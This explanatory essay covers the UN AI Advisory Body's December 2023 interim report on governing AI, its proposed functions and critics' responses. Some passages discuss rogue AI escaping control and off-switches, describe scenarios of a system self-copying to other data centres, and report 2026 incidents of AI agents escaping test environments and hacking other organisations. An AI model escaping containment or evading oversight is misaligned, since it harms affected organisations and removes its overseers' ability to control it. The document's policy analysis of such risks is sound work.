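# The UN High-level Advisory Body's December 2023 interim report on governing AI

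## Who wrote the interim report, and what did it propose?

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) is an interim report on how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. Thirty-nine experts wrote it after the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed them as his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). They launched it on 21 December 2023, two months after their appointment. The report sets out five principles that international AI governance should respect and seven jobs that it should do, but it does not draft a treaty or name an institution. The Advisory Body asked the public to comment before it wrote a final report in 2024.

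The interim report was not binding, and it matters mostly for what came after. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Advisory Body had recommended both, as IISD noted in *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of one of those recommendations. The first of the seven jobs in the interim report already contains the idea behind the panel.

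### Origin and membership

Guterres first proposed an AI advisory body in 2020, in the UN Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. It would bring together member states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups. He wanted it to address three gaps: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI, more than 160 sets of AI ethics principles existed with no common platform to bring them together, and public officials lacked the expertise to oversee the technology.

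The UN began looking for members three years after the 2020 plan, which had envisaged a body of states and organisations. Its call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked for experts who would serve in a personal capacity, so the resulting group was made up of individuals. The UN first planned for "up to 32 experts", according to its page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, but the terms of reference later provided for 38 members and a member Secretary, or 39 people in total. GZERO Media's *The UN takes on AI* (2023) gives the figure as 38, probably because it doesn't count the Secretary.

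Sources also differ on when the body began and how many people were nominated. Guterres announced it at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023, and the members first met, online, the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* and the Advisory Body's own later slides, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, give the start date as 27 October. The slides list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries in the August call, while the UN elsewhere gives a figure of over 2,000 nominations. Member states could nominate people separately from the public call, which may explain the difference.

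The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) gives everyone's position at the time:

- From companies came Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.
- Governments supplied, among others, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, Omar Sultan Al Olama, and Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin.
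- The academics included Wendy Hall of Southampton, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law.
- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, came from the AI safety community, which works on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI.

Executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would thus help to advise on rules for their own employers. Henshall (2023) reports in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that when reporters asked about conflicts of interest, a senior UN official replied that impartiality would "come about organically" from the mix of interests on the body. That reply expressed a hope for balance but gave no rule for when members should recuse themselves. The UN technology envoy's office chose the members, with input from other UN organisations. Civil society groups had already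 complained to the envoy about the timeframe for nominations and the lack of published selection criteria, in a letter titled *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Partners Digital, 2023).

The members split into five working groups, held more than 40 working-group meetings and met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December. The interim report came out two weeks later. They describe it as a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

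The group began its work while governments were pursuing their own AI initiatives. On the day Guterres presented the group, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what he called the world's first AI safety institute, as Verdict reported. Four days later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers. Britain hosted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November, while the EU was negotiating the last points of its AI Act. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the law professor David Kaye (2024) saw these efforts as a global competition for leadership over AI regulation, and read the interim report partly as the UN's claim to a role of its own.

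### The governance deficit

Why should the UN have a role at all? The Advisory Body's answer starts from what its members called a "global governance deficit".

Part of the deficit is an imbalance of power. Developing AI takes data, computing power and skilled people, and only well-resourced states and large technology companies have all three. They also get the rewards. In his remarks at the launch, which the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres had complained that a "handful of companies and countries" held the expertise. The Advisory Body also said that this gap adds to an older one in internet access. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that more than 2.6 billion people were still offline in 2023.

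The other part concerns rules. There were already many guides and principles for AI, with similar language on fairness, accountability and transparency. But governments did not agree on how to apply them, whether to make them binding, or even how to define AI. The Advisory Body wrote that governance in many countries could amount to "self-policing" by those who build and use the systems. Most of the world had no part in writing the rules that did exist.

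The Advisory Body later published figures on that last point. Its slides cover seven international AI initiatives from 2019 to 2024, including the OECD's AI principles, the G7 process and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 took part in none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group. The sample tilts the result because it leaves out initiatives open to every country, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It therefore measures exclusion from smaller groups of countries, though governments were doing much of the work on AI governance in those groups.

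The Advisory Body based its case for a UN role on two further premises. The first was that AI crosses borders, so territorial rules leave gaps. The second was that only the UN has universal membership and a Charter that all its members accept, so only there can a common framework be legitimate. Both premises are hard to deny, but they don't address whether the UN has the capacity for the role. A UN University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), had pointed out that the UN has limited means of technical oversight over companies that are mostly in the United States. It concluded that any UN institution for AI should build norms and consensus and leave technical regulation alone. The Advisory Body conceded that the UN "holds no panacea", but still proposed a wider list of jobs than the working paper had recommended.

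### Five guiding principles

The principles say what any new arrangement should respect. In plain words:

1. Everyone should have a say in governing AI and a chance to benefit from it. That includes small countries, people in the Global South, and groups, such as women, whom technology has historically shut out.
2. Governments must regulate AI in the public interest. "Do no harm" is too low a bar and self-regulation is too weak a tool, so states need binding norms and must enforce them consistently.
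3. Rules for AI should develop together with rules for data. Governments should protect personal data and also encourage data commons, meaning shared public datasets, for problems such as climate change and public health.
4. All countries should buy in, and existing and new institutions should work as a network that also takes in companies, academics and civil society. One inspiration is the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit beside governments.
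5. AI governance should rest on what states have already agreed: the UN Charter, international human rights law, and commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 targets that UN members adopted for 2030.

Few governments would object to most of this. The second principle is the most contentious because it would have states adopt binding rules at a time when several of them preferred voluntary ones.

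### Seven institutional functions

The longest part of the proposal is a list of seven functions that some institution needs to perform, whichever one it is. The Advisory Body looked for organisations that do similar work in other fields and borrowed a few of their features.

The interim report proposed that independent experts assess AI's direction, risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate science for governments. Companies would give the experts access to information. The experts would report "say every six months", much faster than the IPCC, which takes years over each of its main assessments.

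**Make national rules work together (interoperability).** The Advisory Body wanted a Global AI Governance Framework that all UN members would endorse, with existing agencies, notably UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), helping countries make their rules compatible. It added that such a framework might need an international agreement.

**Align standards, safety and risk management.** Many bodies were writing technical standards for AI, with little coordination. The UN could bring states together to agree on common standards, and the new national AI safety institutes could form a network. The Advisory Body cited the UN agencies for civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications as precedents for global standards.

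The interim report proposed **helping people to develop and use AI**. Start-ups in poorer countries need common standards for labelling and testing data, protocols that let them test a product across borders, and clear rules on liability. The report proposed drawing lessons from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

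The interim report proposed pooling talent, computing power and data for the Sustainable Development Goals. Its main example was CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. The Advisory Body imagined a "distributed-CERN" for AI, spread over many countries. It also cited the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the fusion project ITER, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's work spreading peaceful nuclear technology.

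The interim report proposed a function to **watch for dangers and respond to emergencies**. The dangers include easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and, mentioned in one sentence, a rogue AI that escapes control. The main model comes from central banking, where macro-prudential rules aim to keep the whole financial system stable, not just individual banks. The Advisory Body suggested a "techno-prudential" counterpart for AI. For reporting, it drew on the IAEA's practices on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's on disease outbreaks. It had also reviewed the Financial Stability Board, which monitors systemic risk for the large economies.

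The interim report proposes holding states and companies to agreed norms. States could report on AI as they do on the Sustainable Development Goals or in the Universal Periodic Review, where they examine one another's human rights records. The World Trade Organization offers a model for settling disputes.

The wording of this seventh function varies. An early copy has accountability "through binding norms" on its contents page but "based on norms" in the heading above the text. The later typeset edition has "based on norms" in both places. In a press release on launch day, the UN (2023) described the task as "developing binding accountability norms". In the passage itself, the advisory body could not "rule out" that the world would need legally binding norms and enforcement, and it thought non-binding norms could also play an important part.

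A diagram arranges the seven functions by institutional "hardness", in the same order as the list. Horizon scanning and scientific consensus are at the soft end, and norm elaboration, compliance and accountability are at the hard end. The Advisory Body did not define "hardness", but it probably means how much authority states would have to hand over. For example, a compliance system obliges states to let others check on them, while a published assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

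### How long it would take

The Advisory Body then broke the work into 15 subfunctions and estimated how long each would take to set up.

| Time to set up | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; convening and international learning; international coordination |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research and development; policy harmonisation; standard setting |
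| 24–36 months | Norm elaboration (negotiating treaties or non-binding frameworks) |
| More than 36 months | Enforcement; stabilisation and response; monitoring and verification |

The estimates follow the hardness scale fairly closely, with studying and talking first, building and harmonising next, and anything involving compulsion last. The Advisory Body did not show how it reached the figures, so they are best read as informed guesses about politics.

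The sixth function, on dangers and emergencies, would apply if, for example, a freely available AI model turned out to be good at attacking power grids. The Advisory Body points to two subfunctions for such a case. Under enforcement, states would set up schemes to reassure one another, channels for sharing information without exposing commercial or military secrets, and rules on disputes and liability. Under stabilisation and response, they would jointly maintain an emergency capacity, including "off-switches". Each subfunction would take more than 36 months, so neither would have been ready before the end of 2026 even if governments had begun on the day of publication.

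By contrast, the interim report places horizon scanning in the first function and estimates that it needs only 6 to 12 months. On that schedule, there would have been at least two years when countries could spot a cross-border danger in advance but had no joint way to stop it.

The example also shows that the functions and subfunctions don't always match. The title of the sixth function includes reporting incidents, but no subfunction is devoted to it; the closest is the information sharing under enforcement. Enforcement is attached to the sixth function, while the seventh, on compliance, refers to norm elaboration and to monitoring and verification. Such mismatches are unsurprising after two months of drafting by several working groups, but they make the table only a rough guide to who would do what.

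### Functions before institutions

The Advisory Body wrote that it had "taken a form follows function approach", and it declined to propose a single model. The seven functions could be carried out by individual institutions or by a network of them. Waiting made sense because it is easier to agree on what needs doing than on who should be in charge. Also, none of the organisations it had studied fits AI as a whole, since AI has too many uses and too many people have a stake in it. The UN University paper had likewise warned against "copy-pasting" an existing institution.

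The approach had a drawback, though, because functions at the hard end of the scale depend on their institutional form. An emergency response with off-switches means very little until somebody has the authority to use them, whereas a scientific panel can be described without settling who appoints it. The Advisory Body also did not examine how well the institutions it used as models work in their own fields. The civil society organisations GPD and ECNL (2024) pointed out this gap and tried to fill it with a study of 17 governance mechanisms and what each would mean for human rights.

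Under its fourth principle, the Advisory Body wrote that existing institutions were "not enough" and that new functions of coordination and supervision should go to "a new organizational structure". It did not specify what that structure would be, who would pay for it, what powers it would have over companies or whether it would be a UN agency. Its terms of reference allowed this, since they required a high-level analysis of options in 2023 and left any detailed recommendations on a new international agency to the second report.

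### The consultation

A box at the end of the report lists questions for the next phase. Some are practical, such as how to widen access to computing power and whether common testing standards would help start-ups. Others are more fundamental, such as what should trigger a "red line" for AI, as with the ban on human cloning, and who would police it. The list also includes whether the seven functions reflect what global governance can and should do, and which structure would best carry them out.

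People answered through an online form, which the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* reproduces. The form had six boxes: opportunities, risks, principles, functions, other comments on international governance, and anything else. Each box allowed up to 3,000 characters, roughly a page. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, Joanna Bryson (2024) said she repeated points across boxes because she expected different subcommittees to each see only part of her response.

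The consultation form was available only in English, which was awkward because the consultation's first principle was inclusion. The UN apologised, citing limits of time and money. According to the instructions, as reposted in eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, the UN would also treat responses as public. The deadline was 31 March 2024, at 11:59 pm Eastern Time. A commenter under the online forum post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* (2024) wrote that the UN had extended it and was still accepting submissions, but the UN's own notices give only the March date.

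## Did the interim report take the risks of the most advanced AI seriously enough?

The interim report's main statement on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad and irreversible outcome, is one sentence at the end of paragraph 29. In it, the UN AI Advisory Body mentioned "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" that might threaten humanity's existence, and added in brackets that there were debates over "whether and how to assess such threats". The rest of the paragraph is about autonomous weapons, a possible arms race and police use of live biometric surveillance. The members took a position on autonomous weapons, writing that a machine that targets and harms people by itself crosses a "red line", but they reported only that some people were worried about uncontrollable AI.

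The Advisory Body returned to the subject in a few other places. In paragraph 31 they conceded that experts did not agree on how to assess AI's risks, and invoked the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They concluded that uncertainty should not end in "governance paralysis", but did not name any AI risk that called for precaution. In paragraph 70, on emergencies, they wrote that they could not rule out a rogue AI escaping control. Their table of subfunctions includes a class of "untenable" risk as well as the "off-switches".

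So the report mentions the danger, but the members never connected these passages. They did not say whether a model that might escape control would count as an untenable risk, or what the company building it would have to do as a precaution.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The method is part of the explanation. The Advisory Body began with the usual sources of risk: technical faults such as bias and made-up answers, malicious use such as deepfakes, and human responses to machines, such as trusting them too much. It then dismissed a complete list of AI risks as "a fool's errand" and looked at risks from the perspective of those who might be harmed. Box 3 sorts what AI could damage into six categories: individuals, groups, society, the economy, (eco)systems, and values and norms. For example, it puts the use of AI in criminal sentencing under individuals, elections under society, and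 critical infrastructure under (eco)systems.

Box 3 covers harms to children, people with disabilities and countries that depend on foreign technology, as well as the loss of cultural diversity. An engineer's list could easily overlook these because it starts from what a system does wrong rather than who is harmed. Box 3's approach suits the UN, since most of its members use AI built elsewhere.

Box 3 of the interim report, which sorts risks by who or what is harmed, doesn't list loss of control under any heading. Loss of control is hard to place there because it is a cause of harm, and a system that escaped its operators could hurt individuals, markets and governments at once. Autonomous weapons are also a cause of harm, but the box lists them under both individuals and society. Human extinction could go under the "life, safety, security" of individuals, but the examples there are weapons,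 self-driving cars, and AI's interaction with defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The box also gives no idea of scale. It gives about a line each to "fake friends" and the stability of the financial system. A list of victims also offers little help in preventing harm, which usually requires acting on the cause, such as what a model can do or who can get hold of it. These are the faults of a draft, since the members called the box an initial attempt and planned to turn it into a risk assessment framework.

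### The governments at Bletchley had been more direct

Seven weeks earlier, 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a stronger statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They said this was because people might misuse the models or the models might fail to follow human intent, and because nobody understood their capabilities well enough to predict them. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

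The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction or existential risk. The Advisory Body therefore named a worse outcome than the governments had, but committed itself to less. That is a little odd, because its members served in a personal capacity and had less need for diplomatic caution than the United States and China, which both joined the declaration. They also knew about the Bletchley summit, one of nine initiatives they had compared to find gaps. The most likely explanation is that the 39 members disagreed and had two months to write the report. They noted that people were arguing over whether to focus on present or future harms, and some readers, such as Kaye, welcomed their attention to present ones.

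### The case for saying more

Seventeen researchers objected in detail to the wording of paragraph 29 in an April 2024 submission written by Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Twelve of them worked at the institute and four at New York University; the other was the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Saad argued that the paragraph invites doubt about whether existential risk deserves attention at all, because it presents the risk as something people are concerned about, then as a mere possibility, and then adds that people dispute whether to assess it. Saad and his colleagues also pointed out that the Advisory Body mentions the precautionary principle two paragraphs later but doesn't apply it to existential risk.

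The researchers drafted a replacement in which the Advisory Body would state that many experts expect AI to pose an existential threat in the coming decades, and that although the probability is uncertain, precaution calls for effective measures, as it does for pandemics, climate catastrophe and nuclear war. If the Advisory Body would not go that far, they asked it at least to acknowledge that extremely severe outcomes which are hard to remedy call for more caution than others. The fallback is the better argument. To show that many experts are worried, the researchers cited a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and a report commissioned by the US State Department, but a sceptic can answer that the experts may be wrong. The fallback depends only on the premise that some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them, so people can accept it without agreeing on the odds.

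The Global Priorities Institute group also wanted precaution to become a guiding principle in its own right. They borrowed the wording of the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective preventive measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Without the word "cost-effective", the principle could justify almost any ban, but it is hard to work out what is cost-effective against a disaster of unknown probability. The Advisory Body also worried about the harm of using AI too little, which it called "missed uses". Hundreds of millions of students lack good educational materials, and keeping AI from them out of caution could do harm too.

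Their request about open-source models had a clearer drawback. The researchers wanted the fifth institutional function to no longer include promoting the sharing of such models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot take them back. Other people can then strip out the safeguards or train the model further until it shows dangerous abilities. The researchers noted that the Advisory Body itself had described the safety of open models as unsettled, which is a fair point about consistency. But the Advisory Body favored openness for a reason. It compared collections of adaptable models to generic medicines, which poorer countries can use without depending on a few firms. The researchers proposed "selective openness", for example giving people access to safe services but not to the weights. This would spread many of the benefits but leave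 the company that runs the service in charge.

#### Does the sixth function leave existential risk out?

The researchers listed the sixth function, on monitoring and emergencies, among the places where the Advisory Body "conspicuously" failed to mention existential risk. The term is missing there, but they overstated their case. Paragraph 70, which they cited on how quickly threats could emerge, covers easier access to weapons of mass destruction and an AI that escapes control, two of the main ways people think AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

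Paragraph 70 leaves open how bad the result could be and whether anyone could reverse it. This matters for the design of the function, since an emergency response is of little use if the first emergency does too much damage to recover from. The researchers' practical proposals partly address this by asking for advance preparation, with exercises in which states and organisations act out a crisis. In one scenario, somebody discovers that an open-source model poses a biosecurity risk. In another, a system departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres.

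They also suggested conditional commitments, in which states would agree beforehand what to do if a model passed a set threshold of capability or computing power. They might pause development together, limit deployment, or put supply chains and safety testing under strict international oversight. The aim is to stop a race, since a government has less to fear from holding back if its rivals have promised to do the same. It may also find the promise easier to make before it knows who will be ahead. But each state would need to check that the others were keeping their word, and the Advisory Body had put monitoring and verification more than 36 months away.

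#### AI systems that might matter morally

Much of the submission is about the possibility that future AI systems might be conscious or able to suffer, and so have moral standing of their own. The interim report's first guiding principle calls for governance "by and for the benefit of all". The researchers wanted to drop the words "by and", since infants, animals and future people can benefit from governance without taking part in it, and the same might be true of some AI systems. They also called for testing AI systems for signs of consciousness and paying attention to the welfare of any system with a realistic chance of being conscious.

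As evidence, they cited two surveys. Fewer than 10% of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI systems, and about 3% of consciousness scientists denied that machines could ever have it. This doesn't show that most of these experts believe machines could be conscious, but it is enough to support the modest claim that the question deserves study.

The researchers acknowledged that this is in tension with their other requests. Keeping an AI system under control may require invasive monitoring, restriction or deletion, each of which could wrong a system with moral standing. They asked the Advisory Body to look for ways to avoid the conflict, and to include both existential risk and moral standing in its planned "deep dives".

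### An observatory for AI

Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can evade human control, for instance by deceiving their users or designers, proposed creating a UN AI Observatory and said little about the interim report's wording. The proposal does not depend on settling whether AI could end humanity.

The observatory would begin with the science of evaluations, which systematically measure what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. The field was young, and Apollo warned that unreliable tests could lead governments to misjudge risks or let companies release unsafe systems. Researchers needed to know whether a test measured the property they cared about or only a stand-in for it, and whether repeating the test gave the same result. They also needed to test systems again after release, because a model that was safe in isolation may stop being safe once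 it is connected to the internet. The observatory would also hold a yearly conference and help researchers find funding and computing power.

It would also link the national AI safety institutes through a protected channel. Apollo did not expect every country to have a robust testing regime within five years, so countries without one would need the findings of countries with one. Sharing information would also make it harder for a company to exploit differences between countries, such as how much a model must change before it needs new tests.

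The observatory would also record harms, near misses and incidents, using reports from companies and national databases. Where a country had no database, the observatory would collect reports from companies itself and pass them to the government. Researchers could report flaws in return for rewards, as they already do in cybersecurity, and whistleblowers would have a secure channel if states agreed. If a system caused serious harm in one region, regulators elsewhere could then quickly take it off the market.

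Apollo's business is evaluation, so it had an interest in UN support for the field. Even so, its proposed incident database addressed a real gap, since the Advisory Body had no subfunction for reporting incidents. The plan's weak point is that it relies on companies to report their own failures, and Apollo did not explain what would happen to companies that didn't.

Others asked for similar things more briefly. *Help the UN design global governance structures for AI* (Wiaterek, 2024) encouraged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI catastrophe write, to respond to the consultation. Wiaterek's own priority was an active role for the "Global Majority", the countries where most people live. Hugo Wong, who posted his comments below her post, wanted safeguards built into AI systems from the start, clear enforcement powers, and a reporting system like the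 one the US Food and Drug Administration uses for the side effects of medicines.

### The case for saying less

Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, thought that the Advisory Body had already conceded too much to this way of thinking. In the response she wrote with her student Barbora Bromová, she argued that AI is a set of programming techniques and the digital services that use them, not a single thing or an actor. She complained that the Advisory Body at times wrote as if AI were "like a monster from space", against which the world must unite.

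Bryson objected that saying "AI" does things hides the responsibility of the people who build, sell and use it. She rejected the idea that liability for AI is unclear, arguing that whoever sold a product is liable for the harm it does unless they can prove that somebody misused it. She also thought that the Advisory Body had made AI seem "unknowable and almost ungovernable", which helps companies that don't want rules. Apollo had mentioned astronomy when explaining its choice of name, and Bryson disliked the word "observatory" because people build observatories to watch the stars, which they cannot control.

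Bryson's edits to the sixth function follow from this. She rewrote the sentence on rogue AI to say that a system might escape control "temporarily", and gave as examples stock market flash crashes and strange airline prices, which people quickly corrected. She asked the Advisory Body to delete the next paragraph, on the "techno-prudential" model, and to classify the risks of uses instead of models. She called the subfunction with the off-switches "silly but mostly harmless", but considered monitoring and verification "essential". She nearly agreed on this with the researchers whose worries she did not share, since conditional commitments would be worth little without monitoring and verification.

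Bryson was right that the report's prose treats AI as one thing. A sentence such as "the full impacts of AI are not yet known" lumps together spam filters and weapons. But the fear of losing control requires only a single system that does something its operators did not intend and cannot stop, which is exactly how Saad's group described its scenario. Bryson also wanted to delete the statement that the science of AI is at an early stage, arguing that it ignores decades of good work. A company can know exactly how it trained a model, though, and still be unable to predict what the model will do, as the governments at Bletchley had admitted.

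She also claimed that people dispute the need for binding rules much less than existential risk, and urged the Advisory Body to endorse such rules and stop discussing existential risk. Her claim may have been true of the lawyers and political scientists she had in mind, but it was doubtful for governments, since several preferred what the Advisory Body called "non-binding nudges".

The deeper disagreement is about when governments should regulate. Bryson held that they normally regulate known harms, so it is acceptable for regulation to lag behind technology. That works well for faulty products and biased algorithms, where a court or legislature can correct the mistake later. Saad and his colleagues worried about harms that can't be corrected. Whether Bryson's rule is sensible or reckless depends on how plausible such harms are. Neither side had room to argue this properly in 3,000 characters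 per box.

Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. Loss of control is therefore no longer hypothetical, although these incidents are far from an existential catastrophe. They also support Bryson's case for binding rules, because the EU's AI Act allowed the European Commission to demand answers from both companies and prepare formal investigations. However, Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing.

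## What else did respondents say was wrong or missing?

David Kaye, who had written on AI and human rights for the UN in 2018, published the fullest legal critique in February 2024. He thought the Advisory Body was right to start from rules that every UN member has already accepted. Of the main efforts to regulate AI at the time, he considered only the Council of Europe's draft treaty to be expressly founded on international law. He praised the report's attention to countries that neither build AI nor write its rules, and he would have put the fifth guiding principle, on the UN Charter and human rights law, first. But he complained that the report's proposals did not follow from the problems it identified, concentrated power and uneven harm, and he judged each proposal by whether it would change either one.

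Most other critics answered the consultation. Those who published their answers were mainly campaign groups, academics and industry bodies; few were governments. They are a small, self-selected part of those the Advisory Body heard from. It engaged more than 2,000 experts and stakeholders, according to a UN description reproduced in Backer (2024), *UN AI Advisory Body*. Time also limited who could answer. Kiden, Stahl, Townsend and colleagues (2024), who wrote *Responsible AI Governance* for a British research network, complained that the timeline was too short to consult the network properly. The published answers are therefore a good guide to what people objected to, but not to how many shared those objections.

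### Concentrated power

Kaye found it "puzzling" that a report about concentrated power never mentioned competition law, which exists to restrain dominant companies. The UN AI Advisory Body did list "competitive markets" among the goals of governance and included "power concentration" in its box of risks. As a remedy, it proposed giving more people access to data, computing power and talent. Kaye thought this sound, but asked whether regulators would order companies to share or states would offer them incentives, and who would enforce the arrangement across borders.

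AlgorithmWatch (2024), in *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype*, also asked the members to address market concentration, not just describe it. Derechos Digitales (2024), a Latin American digital rights group, wanted states to be free to tax technology companies and use antitrust law against them. Research ICT Africa (2024), in *RIA provides feedback on the UN’s interim report on AI governance*, agreed with the diagnosis and called for redress and redistribution because the Global South bears a disproportionate share of the harm.

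The Advisory Body could have advised states on competition law, since it gave them plenty of advice on other national matters. The best excuse for the omission is that national and regional authorities are responsible for competition law, and the UN has no such authority of its own.

In a response for the Council on Economic Policies, a think tank, Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) thought it "premature" for the report to state as a fact that the benefits of AI go largely to a few. She argued that only very large companies or rich governments may be able to afford to build AI, but the gains spread once it is part of everyday software. She also pointed to early studies of AI at work, which had found that the least experienced and least skilled workers gained most. She had a point about benefits, but a worker who gains from a model still has no say in how its owner builds or prices it.

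### Should national rules fit together?

If concentration is the problem, Kaye asked, "why is interoperability the solution?" He could not see why a country must make its data protection rules work with those of a country that takes a very different approach. The only clear value he saw was predictability for multinational companies, and he suggested that having diverse rules might be a way to counter their power.

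Derechos Digitales asked the Advisory Body to delete every reference to legal interoperability until its implications were clear. The group feared a "race to the bottom" and said each state should be able to keep a risky product off its market or impose extra obligations on companies. It also wanted the Body to advise against trade agreements that prevent states from doing so.

CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies, took a different view. It argued in a later UN consultation that national rules based on voluntary international standards make AI cheaper to adopt, particularly for small firms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was also still promoting "interoperability and compatibility" in 2026. Kiden and her colleagues wanted countries to harmonise their principles, including in trade agreements. Yet they noted that trade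 agreements had already narrowed governments' power to audit AI, for example by barring them from requiring the disclosure of source code. Derechos Digitales had much the same danger in mind.

The interim report contains a better answer to Kaye than he allowed. The Advisory Body wrote that different regulatory approaches need space to coexist, and warned against overemphasising technical interoperability without progress on other norms. It also wanted start-ups, especially in the Global South, to be able to test and sell their products across borders. Incompatible rules may protect large companies from small competitors that can't pay for lawyers in every market. But the Advisory Body never spelled out this argument, and Kaye was right that it had given no proper reason for harmonising.

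Interoperability prevents a race to the bottom if countries agree on a common minimum that each may exceed. But if each must admit whatever another has approved, the laxest regulator sets the standard for all. Derechos Digitales expected interoperable governance to cause such a race, whereas the final report, whose summary Backer reprints, would defend it as a way to avert "regulatory races to the bottom". Nordås had already asked for a close study of what interoperability means in practice, because it seemed to be the solution whenever countries could not agree on standards. Until the Advisory Body explained that, nobody could tell whether it was proposing what Kaye and Derechos Digitales opposed.

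### Human rights bodies, gender and the environment

The Advisory Body never mentioned the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, an omission Kaye called "glaring". That office and the independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council had done significant work on AI. The Advisory Body cited the UN Global Compact, under which businesses make voluntary commitments, but not the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out states' duty to address harms by companies and companies' responsibility to prevent them. Kaye suggested that the members take a particular harm, such as election disinformation, and work out which rules of international law apply and who could enforce them.

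Derechos Digitales proposed three additions based on the High Commissioner's work: human rights impact assessments at every stage of an AI system's life, a ban on systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces. The Advisory Body had mentioned impact assessments, but only as a "best practice" that a global framework might spread. The Indian organisation IT for Change also asked for more emphasis on rights.

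The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, wanted the rights of women, gender non-conforming people and marginalised communities to guide decisions about AI. *APC's feedback to the interim report* (2024) asked the Advisory Body to treat women and girls as people who build and govern AI as well as people it affects. It also asked for gender-responsive national policies, public money to give all women safe access to AI infrastructure, and attention to access in refugee camps and war zones. The Body's members had acknowledged the exclusion of women under their first guiding principle and made gender a theme of their work, so APC was mostly asking for more detail.

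Kaye said that, apart from an early case study on climate solutions, the environment appeared only late in the report, in the third function. This is slightly unfair, because the Advisory Body also wrote that governance must account for AI's environmental costs and proposed, under the first function, to set standards for measuring them. But the case study supports his point, since it spends more than a page on how AI could help against climate change and only one sentence, at the end, on AI's use of energy and water. Kiden and her colleagues wanted rules on reporting AI's environmental costs, on disposing of old hardware, and on whether the electricity comes from renewable sources.

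AlgorithmWatch thought the report's whole treatment of opportunities was wrong. It argued that the world fails to deal with climate change because it doesn't take the necessary measures, not because it lacks information, and it called the praise for AI early-warning systems sarcasm at best and cynicism at worst. That criticism goes too far, because a flood warning can save lives even if it doesn't cut emissions, and AI-based flood warnings already covered over 80 countries. AlgorithmWatch also complained of a "false balance" between risks and opportunities, but another campaign group, the APC, applauded the "overall balance".

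### Binding or voluntary rules?

AlgorithmWatch called the institutional functions "shockingly under-ambitious", because it counted six of the seven as observation, soft law or self-regulation. It wanted the Advisory Body to study existing binding laws and show how other countries could adopt similar ones. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, already covered the recommender systems of online platforms, and Japan had a law on the transparency and fairness of such platforms. AlgorithmWatch did not ask for a global treaty, which it considered unrealistic at a time of growing conflict between countries.

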